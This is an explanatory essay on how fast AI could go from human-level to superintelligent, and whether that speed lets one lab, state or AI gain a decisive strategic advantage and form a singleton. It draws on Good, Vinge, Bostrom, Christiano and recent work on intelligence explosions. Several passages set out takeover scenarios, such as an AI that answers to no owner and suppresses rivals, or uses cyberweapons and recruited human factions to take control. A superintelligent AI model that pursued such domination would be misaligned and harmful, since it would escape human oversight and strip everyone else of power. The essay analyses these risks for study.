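# Takeoff speed and the distribution of power: one dominant actor or many augmented humans

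## The question and the terms it uses

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. Nobody knows how long this period would last, but its length may affect whether power ends up with one actor or stays spread among many.

Suppose a single laboratory's system reaches the level of a good human researcher in March, and by the end of April it does in an afternoon what the rest of the field does in a year. No rival has begun the same improvement, and no parliament has held a hearing. Whoever controls the system (or the system itself, if nobody does) can now do things no one else can prevent. Now suppose the same improvement takes twenty years. Hundreds of firms sell systems nearly as good as the best one, and millions of people use them for work they once couldn't do. Some of those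 people also have brain implants. No firm, state or person is ever far enough ahead to give orders to the rest.

The laboratory's case is a *hard takeoff*, which takes days or months, too short for rivals and institutions to respond in the usual way. The twenty-year case is a *soft takeoff*, which takes years or decades. Each case pairs a speed with an outcome, and people dispute the pairing. Speed might determine the outcome, make one outcome more likely, or matter less than who owns the chips and whether ideas leak. Asking which of these is true requires terms for speed that assume nothing about the outcome, and vice versa. Much of the existing vocabulary mixes the two.

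### Good's explosion and Vinge's second road

The laboratory's case goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the paragraph that people now quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, introduces the idea with this paragraph in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good had already sketched the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good 1959), where he expected machines to take over every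 problem of science and technology and left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of humanity.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop, but no figure for how long each pass takes, so an explosion in his sense could take a weekend or thirty years. It also leaves open whether the improved designs stay with the organization that develops them. It is therefore safer to use *intelligence explosion* to mean only a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Under this definition, an explosion and a hard takeoff can each happen without the other, and some well-known forecasts do separate them. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough leaps for a hard takeoff before self-improvement gets going.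 The alignment researcher Paul Christiano holds nearly the opposite view, that an explosion is very likely but takeoff will be "slow".

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added a second route to the one Good described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that are themselves superhuman, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He contrasted AI projects with *intelligence amplification*, the improvement of people through networks and interfaces, and thought amplification was very likely easier because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. For example, he thought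 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

Amplifying people would not necessarily keep power spread out, because the source of a new ability is separate from its distribution. A hundred amplified people could dominate everyone else, and cheap AI could serve billions. Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he gave up that hope in the same essay. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might even turn out more benign.

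Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge is right, the dominant actor after a hard takeoff could be the AI rather than the laboratory that built it.

### What an actor could do, and how the world is ordered

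The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual terms for the one-winner outcome. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little now. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy, so a state that could ruin all its rivals but could not survive their reply would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

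A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specifies that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

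A singleton can take many forms, some of them loose. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a population whose members have all come to share the same fundamental values, and a moral code whose followers favour one another until holdouts find it advantageous to join. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. A singleton could still contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does.

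An actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage without ever producing a singleton, which is a condition of the whole world. Bostrom's historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and may have had, or been able to build, a decisive military lead. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and no singleton formed, either by treaty or by force.

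In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group argued about whether the lead was decisive. One objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used its lead to dominate the world, but noted that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same. This distinction matters for AI too, because "the leading project" may mean a state, a firm, or a few people within the firm.

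Even with a certain advantage, people have reasons to hold back. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, and the human toll of conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable. Conspirators also have to fear one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people of whom sixty could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has some reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom expects these restraints to work less well on a superintelligent AI, because a single unified agent has no factions and a large enough technological lead would let it take over with little loss. The advantage would therefore usually lead to a singleton in the AI case, but this is a prediction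 about motives and losses and does not follow from the definition.

A singleton can also form when nobody holds a decisive advantage. Bostrom describes how broad support for one could grow gradually as arms races and similar problems became more pressing, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. States of equal strength could in principle agree on a common authority with real powers over all of them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence was the long growth of social organisation from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, which has nothing to do with the speed of AI. So the arrival of a singleton would not by itself show that anyone had gained a decisive advantage.

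### Short, sudden, local

Writers who speak of a hard takeoff often mean one that is short, sudden and *local*. In a sudden takeoff, ability jumps well above the trend of past progress. In a local one, the gains stay inside one project and do not spread across the economy. Only shortness is part of the definition given above. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of a long public debate disputing locality, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) has a section on "local versus distributed" explosions. Bostrom also distinguishes the share of the world economy that takes part in a takeoff from how steep the takeoff is.

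Bostrom defines his three classes of takeoff by duration alone. He measures from when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity.

- A *slow* takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People can negotiate treaties, train new experts and mobilise campaigns, and can try one approach after another.
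- A *moderate* takeoff lasts months or years. People can turn existing institutions to the problem, but have no time to build new ones. A project might stay secret, and the turmoil might give small groups an outsized influence.
- A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Nobody need notice anything before it is over, and the result depends on preparations that people made beforehand.

A hard takeoff, as defined above, covers Bostrom's fast class and the quicker end of his moderate class. A soft takeoff covers the rest. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule a slow one out.

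Bostrom fixes the human baseline at its 2014 level, even if individuals later become more capable. That makes sense for timing a machine's progress, but the baseline would stay the same even if augmentation had doubled everyone's abilities. For the distribution of power, the relevant gap is between the leader and the people alive at the time.

Christiano proposed judging takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano expected a slow takeoff but put the chance of a fast one at about a third.

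Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be much faster than growth has been in recent decades. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Bostrom calculated that if growth continued from 2014 at the rate of the previous fifty years, the world would be 4.8 times richer by 2050, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen years.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish a capabilities takeoff, how quickly AI improves, from an impact takeoff, how quickly its effect on the world grows. Christiano's test measures impact takeoff. If AI improved steadily but firms were slow to adopt it, output might barely change for years and then double in one, and the test would classify the takeoff as fast even though technical progress had been gradual. If a laboratory kept a superintelligent system secret, the system might not affect output figures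 until the laboratory acted.

How do these definitions cope with a rise that is perfectly smooth and still very quick? Let world output follow the curve

$$Y(t) = \frac{C}{T-t},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $T$ a fixed date. At any moment the next doubling takes half of the time left until $T$. Eight years before $T$, output needs four years to double; the doubling after that takes two years, and the one after that takes one. The curve has no jump anywhere. It passes Christiano's test and counts as slow. Yet only three years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the end of the one-year doubling, and one year later the formula gives infinite output, which just means that some physical limit would have to stop the process before then. The example is not far-fetched, since Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in hyperbolic growth of roughly this kind, as AISafety.info notes.

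A simple model of Bostrom's behaves similarly, and its equation is smooth throughout. An AI doubles in capacity every eighteen months until its own work contributes as much to its improvement as everyone else's does. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI's capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of that point.

A “slow” takeoff in the sense of a smooth one can still be fast. People often miss this, and an online essay complains about the confusion in its title, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, yet the slope is too dangerous to ski down. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human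 jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. A smooth rise still gives some warning, because people live through the earlier doublings before the last ones arrive. Whether it leaves rivals close together depends on *lead time*, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability.

The opposite case is a sudden jump that everyone shares. Bostrom describes how AI could jump from below human level to far above it when somebody finds one key insight that programmers have long missed. Suppose the finders publish the insight, it runs on ordinary computers, and within a week forty firms and a dozen governments are using it. This takeoff is short and sudden, and it counts as fast under Christiano's test if output immediately responds by doubling within a year. But it is not local, and no firm or government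 gains a decisive strategic advantage from the jump alone. If the finders had kept the insight to themselves, the same jump would have been the standard route to a single winner. The outcome here depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to others by sale, publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

Publishing an insight does not always share the gains, though. If using it required computers that only three firms owned, no one else could benefit from it directly, even though everyone knew how it worked.

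### Who counts as augmented

*Augmentation* means increasing what people can do mentally through AI tools, brain-computer interfaces, drugs or genetics. The definition covers two quite different kinds of person and excludes a third that people often include by mistake.

A person can benefit from AI without being augmented by it. An engineer who runs a business by directing a hundred AI agents is augmented, and so is a chemist whose memory and concentration a drug has improved, because both can do more than they could before. A retired bus driver whose heart was cured thanks to AI research, and who receives a monthly share of the wealth that AI produces, is better off but no more able. A whole population could live like the bus driver under a singleton. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that guarantees security, handles a few minimal tasks of government, and is otherwise almost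 undetectable in people's daily lives. These people might be very content, but they would have no power to change the arrangement.

The engineer's position depends on access, which a supplier can charge for or cut off, and on whether her instructions add anything. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of humans and chess programs, to see what a person could do with a machine's power. Two decades later, a participant in Grace's reading group cited a contest in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with the older program Rybka, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish 5 playing alone. The match shows only that human advice did not make up for the weaker program, not that the advice was worthless. Human direction can also become a formality. Even in the happiest future Vinge could picture, people who stayed unaltered might be given only "the appearance of being masters of godlike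 slaves".

The chemist's improvement is in her own brain, which makes it more secure if the change is genetic, because no supplier can withdraw a gene. If she relies on a drug, she still needs someone to supply it. Implants make the distinction between the chemist and the engineer less clear. Bostrom expects most of the intelligence in an advanced brain-computer system to eventually be in the computer, so someone with such an implant may be closer to a person directing an AI than to a person with a better brain.

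*Distributed augmentation* is the outcome in which many people gain comparable added ability and none can dominate the rest. Vinge's sinister elite does not qualify because too few people gain. A world of rival AI companies and a comfortable, passive public does not qualify either, though it contains no singleton. Distributed augmentation can also coexist with a singleton. If augmented citizens with roughly equal abilities governed themselves through a democratic world republic, that republic would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but no person or faction in it would be a dominant actor like the one in the laboratory's case.

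## The argument from a fast takeoff to a single winner

The best-known argument for expecting one winner comes from the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It compares the length of the takeoff with the lead time between competing projects, and it has four steps:

1. Projects that pursue the same technology are usually some months or years apart.
2. If the takeoff is shorter than that, the leading project completes it before the next project begins.
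3. The leader then has a vastly superhuman system while everyone else has, at best, something near human level. That is enough for a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader, or its AI, uses the advantage to suppress its rivals, and a singleton forms.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts three weeks. When it finishes, its nearest rival is still more than five months of ordinary research away from the level at which the leader's takeoff began. Bostrom considers it almost certain that if takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will finish before any other starts its own.

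If the takeoff lasted twenty years, a rival six months behind the leader would start when only a fortieth of that time had passed. Bostrom expects several projects to rise together in a takeoff this slow, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. He thinks a takeoff of months or a few years could produce either a single winner or several competing projects.

The claim that a slow takeoff prevents a single winner doesn't follow from the claim that a fast one produces a single winner. The four steps describe one way to get a single winner. A slow takeoff rules out that way, but there might be others. For example, the leader could grow faster than its rivals for many years, or buy them. One historical case in favour of the claim about slow takeoffs is the Industrial Revolution, when a few leading nations kept one another in check. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive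 strategic advantage* offers this example but defends the opposite view.

### How far apart rivals have been

Bostrom estimated the gap between the first and second country to acquire each of six technologies that the Cold War superpowers wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
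| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

A three-week takeoff would be shorter than every gap in the table. A one-year takeoff would be shorter than the gaps for the two bombs and the multiple-warhead missile, but longer than the other three.

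Six cases are a small sample, and Bostrom acknowledges that the gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on which abilities count as equivalent. For example, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, about nine months after the American test. Bostrom lists a gap of 36 months because he counts only the 1955 bomb, which drew most of its power from fusion.

The gaps also measure only how far the runner-up was behind the leader. The United States sent a person into space one month after the Soviet Union did, but China, the third country to do so, didn't succeed until 2003. One close rival may be enough to prevent a singleton, but power would still be concentrated among very few actors.

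How well do these cases carry over to AI? Software is much easier to copy than a rocket, and Bostrom notes that a thief could carry off an early self-improving AI on a portable drive. On the other hand, ideas can stay secret for years even when they need no uranium or launch pads. Cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency knew the two most important ideas in public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. This is weak evidence about an open race, though, since the academics didn't know there was anyone to catch up with. Among current AI models, openly released ones trail the best closed ones by about four months, on an estimate that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

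The gap between the first two projects to finish also depends on how many are competing. If many well-funded projects finish at randomly varying times, the first two will probably finish close together. Bostrom doubts that there will be many, because strategic technologies have usually attracted only a handful of serious contenders. He also expects some gap to remain even if rivals watch each other closely, since a project that has taken the wrong approach may need many months to switch.

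A member of Grace's reading group found this puzzling because a government with access to the leader's code could run it itself. Another member replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Neither obstacle seems likely to cause more than months of delay, but the argument is about leads of that length.

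The Cold War cases are a poor guide to AI in one respect. Unlike the first satellite, which did not help the Soviet Union build the second, an AI that does AI research might help its owner build the next AI. The owner's lead in ability may then grow even if its lead in months stays the same.

### What six months are worth

Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, with the follower always $L$ months behind. Let their software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, double every $D$ months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

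$$R = 2^{L/D}.$$

A six-month lead puts the leader 2 times ahead if the doubling time is six months, and 64 times ahead if it is one month.

This formula makes Bostrom's comparison more precise. Let a takeoff consist of ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold rise. (Ten is an arbitrary choice, and more doublings would make the contrast sharper.) A six-month lead then has the following values:

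| Length of takeoff | Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 32 times |
| 10 months | 1 month | 64 times |
| 6 months | 18 days | 1,024 times |

In the last row, the leader finishes its takeoff just as the follower begins, as in Bostrom's argument. But the leader can be far ahead even when the two takeoffs overlap. If the takeoff lasts twice as long as the lead, both projects are taking off at the same time for half of it, and the leader is still 32 times ahead. The leader's advantage is small only if the takeoff lasts many times longer than the lead.

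In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would itself shrink. Let the first doubling take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the last, figures that Chan and colleagues derive from estimates of the returns to AI research. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$t(n) = 4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{\,n}}{1-0.76}$$

months. The leader starts at month 0. The follower reaches the same starting point at month 6 and then repeats the leader's path.

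- At month 6 the leader is 2.6 times as efficient as the follower.
- At month 12 the leader has reached 13 times the starting level and the follower 2.6 times, so the gap is a factor of 5.
- At month 17 the leader has reached about 400 times the starting level and the follower about 9 times, so the gap is a factor of 43.

The follower is still exactly six months behind and has made no mistakes. But the leader fitted 5.4 doublings into its most recent six months, compared with 1.4 in its first six. (The formula gives infinite efficiency just before month 19, so it must stop being accurate at some point before then.)

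The gap widens because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the doubling time were constant, however short, the gap would remain the same factor. If each doubling took 30% longer than the last, the gap would shrink from a factor of 2.4 at month 6 to 1.7 at month 17. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists the widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

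Bostrom makes the same point with two cyclists climbing a hill. The distance between them grows once the one in front reaches the top and starts down the other side. He also gives an example of a one-year takeoff in which one project has a six-month lead. Each project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month 12, while the follower, which started at month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader could get a decisive strategic advantage, although both projects were taking off together for half the year.

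Some forecasts involve takeoffs about this short. In his 2024 Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000 or more, into a year or less. If that progress came at a steady rate over twelve months, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of about 300. He expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to be the most important bottleneck, and thought the hardest parts of a researcher's job might delay full automation by a couple of years. But he did not think any of the obstacles he considered was sure to prevent an intelligence explosion.

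### Copying, selling and stealing

A follower six months behind could catch up by stealing the leader's system. If it did so at month 17 of the accelerating example, the 43-fold gap in software would disappear as soon as the follower got the copy running. In another Situational Awareness essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher from an American laboratory and start its own intelligence explosion. It might even overtake the United States by taking less care. On this account, a fast takeoff makes the value of a lead depend heavily on security, because a single theft can erase a larger advantage.

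Bostrom agrees that imitation usually helps the followers, but he doesn't think it helps them more as the gap grows. A follower that is too far behind may not understand the leader's latest advances, or may lack the equipment to use them. A strong enough leader could also stop information from leaking or sabotage its competitors. And if the leading project is mostly an AI, it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

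These arguments apply mainly late in a takeoff. Grace observes that before the crossover, most of the improvement in a system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. If so, the leader can pull away only once its AI is doing most of the work of improving itself, and its rivals have until then to catch up.

A leader may also spread its technology by selling it. Christiano made a similar argument in a short dissent for Grace's reading group. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, because they are more useful on a larger scale. A small group that keeps its invention to itself will do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the invention makes up for the difference in size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget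 would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. He thought this was conceivable but unlikely.

Another member, diegocaleiro, replied that a project needn't outproduce the world to dominate it. It could concentrate on a small but important target, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth rather than create it. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to succeed in seizing other people's.

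Christiano's figure of 10,000 depends on a billion-dollar budget. A project that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size, and leading AI companies have grown a great deal since 2014. Chan and colleagues report that these companies now invest more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A factor of 43 or 64 would have been far too small for Christiano's small team, but it might be enough for a very large firm or a state.

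His point about selling doesn't depend on the budget, though. Grace imagines a lone inventor of writing who considers hoarding it to seize power alone. The inventor would probably do better to share it, even though hoarding might look clever because writing speeds up further invention.

### From better software to power over others

Even if no one copies the leader, a 43-fold lead in software efficiency multiplies the AI work done per chip, which is not the same as multiplying power by 43. A follower with ten times as many chips would reduce the gap in total AI work to a factor of about 4. The software lead also would not change either project's soldiers, factories or land.

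The number could also be too low. Ord points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", because they count how much AI work is available and leave out how intelligent the workers are. A leader could use some of its efficiency to build smarter systems instead of running more copies. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. So the ratio measures how much faster the leader can do thinking that both sides can already do, and is a poor measure of what happens when one side can think of things the other can't.

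Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that such an advantage could be turned into military dominance. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had had time to dig in. The coalition beat it in a ground war of a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argues that superintelligent researchers could make decades of military progress so quickly that a lead of one to three years would be equally decisive, even against an enemy's nuclear weapons. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

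The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles against equal numbers. But the coalition had spent decades inventing, building and deploying its equipment. An AI that designed the equivalent in a month would still need people or machines to manufacture it. The victory also fell well short of domination. The coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years.

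Nuclear weapons show how long it can take to turn an invention into an advantage. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, the bombs the United States produced during the Second World War were only about as cost-effective as ordinary firebombing, counting the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, with more than a hundred bombs in the stockpile, they were about ten times cheaper for the same number of deaths. The essay's guess is that a four-year nuclear lead would be decisive and a two-year lead would not. The United States had a four-year lead and did not dominate the world, so either four years was not enough or the United States chose not to use its advantage.

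The leader's gap therefore has to be large and last long enough to build whatever turns ability into control. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests asking of any proposed route to domination what materials it needs, who could use it, what could counter it, and how long the actor would need to control the superintelligence. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a bioweapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours of access might therefore manage something with a cyberweapon but could not build a nuclear weapon. Chan and colleagues also single out cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In other areas, they say, experiments and supply chains for specialised materials could hold back even a generally superhuman AI.

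An actor can sometimes take power with few materials of its own because other people supply them. In the reading group, Joshua Fox cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each of which began with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had done much of the damage and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish. The rebels may be the most relevant part of the example, because an AI or its owner could also recruit factions that wanted to use the AI against their enemies. But allies can change sides, so a ruler who depends on them is less secure than one who can shut down every rival army at the press of a button.

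Bostrom uses the push-button case to defend the last step of the argument. A nation that could disarm the others without killing anyone, or persuade most of their citizens to support a world government, would lack one of the main reasons for restraint that applied after 1945. But either ability would require a far larger lead than the minimum needed for victory, and a nation with only that minimum would still face most of what deterred the United States.

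### Three durations

Bostrom's argument compares two lengths of time, but distributed augmentation brings in another. The outcome depends on how these three compare:

- *The length of the takeoff.*
- *Catch-up time.* This is the lead time, seen from the follower's side.
- *Augmentation time.* How long it takes to give large numbers of people enough added ability that the owners of the best AI cannot dominate them.

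If the takeoff is shorter than the catch-up time, or only a few times longer, the leader can get very far ahead of everyone. Bostrom's argument is strongest in this case. If the takeoff is many times longer than the catch-up time but shorter than the augmentation time, several firms or states may balance one another while most people take no part, as in the space race. Only a takeoff much longer than both leaves time for distributed augmentation. Even then, somebody has to provide the augmentation, and people have to be able to get it.

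Augmentation time varies widely with the method. A person can start using an AI tool within minutes, if its owner permits it, while genetic changes to embryos take effect only as the children grow up. Bostrom thought this delay counted strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by the genetic route. For the same reason, a generation of genetically enhanced people could affect a five-year AI takeoff only if their parents had acted well before it began.

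The three durations also affect one another. Theft can cut the catch-up time to almost nothing, and a leader that uses its AI to guard its secrets can lengthen it. Chan and colleagues speculate that AI could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces, which would shorten the augmentation time. But a shorter takeoff raises the level augmented people must reach by any given date. Takeoff length is the hardest of the three to estimate from history, because no earlier technology has done most of the research that improved it.

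## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up

When AI does AI research, each improvement adds to the research capacity for the next one. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress speeds up if research capacity grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

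Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Once AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows with the AI's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it rises in proportion to ability, ability grows only at a constant rate. Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low around human level, but he had no measurements of it.

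Yudkowsky had asked much the same question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system gets by using its thinking to improve its thinking. His evidence came from chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had taken evolution longer. This is evidence about what a larger brain can do, but it doesn't show how hard the next idea in machine learning will be to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, quote his forecast of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", which leaves nearly every speed open.

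### The growth equation

More recent work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research leads to economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is above 0, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower percentage gains.

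The returns to research effort, $r$, are the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. To see why, rearrange the equation:

$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta E^{\lambda}$$

If twice as many researchers had worked at every date, $A^{\beta}$ would have grown $2^{\lambda}$ times as much. Once the starting level is negligible compared with this growth, $A$ would be $2^{\lambda/\beta}$ times as large. Doubling the research effort therefore doubles software quality $r = \lambda/\beta$ times.

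While humans do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this gives the growth rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c = k^{\lambda}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as $r$ being above 1.

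For example, let $\lambda$ be 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If $\beta$ is 2, then $r$ is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long. In this second case AI still improves AI, but there is no explosion, because if the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years.

The step $E = kA$ is easy to justify when an improvement lets the same AI run on fewer chips, but harder when it makes each AI more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to $A$, which they call potentially questionable.

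### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures research effort by the number of published papers and compares the growth in that number with estimates of how fast software improved. The central estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

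The estimates are very uncertain, though. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are compatible with progress either accelerating or dying out.

Counting papers also misses a lot of relevant research. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, but papers on computer vision don't count as research on language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show research effort growing more slowly, which would make $r$ higher. They also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume a constant pace.

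They also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers, using OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give an $r$ of about 0.96, just below the threshold. So whether $r$ exceeds the threshold depends on how one measures research effort, even for the same kind of AI.

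Davidson and Houlden started with one of the better measurements and adjusted it step by step for what it leaves out.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Start with training efficiency in computer vision, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
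| Allow for computing power for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for no new, larger scales of hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

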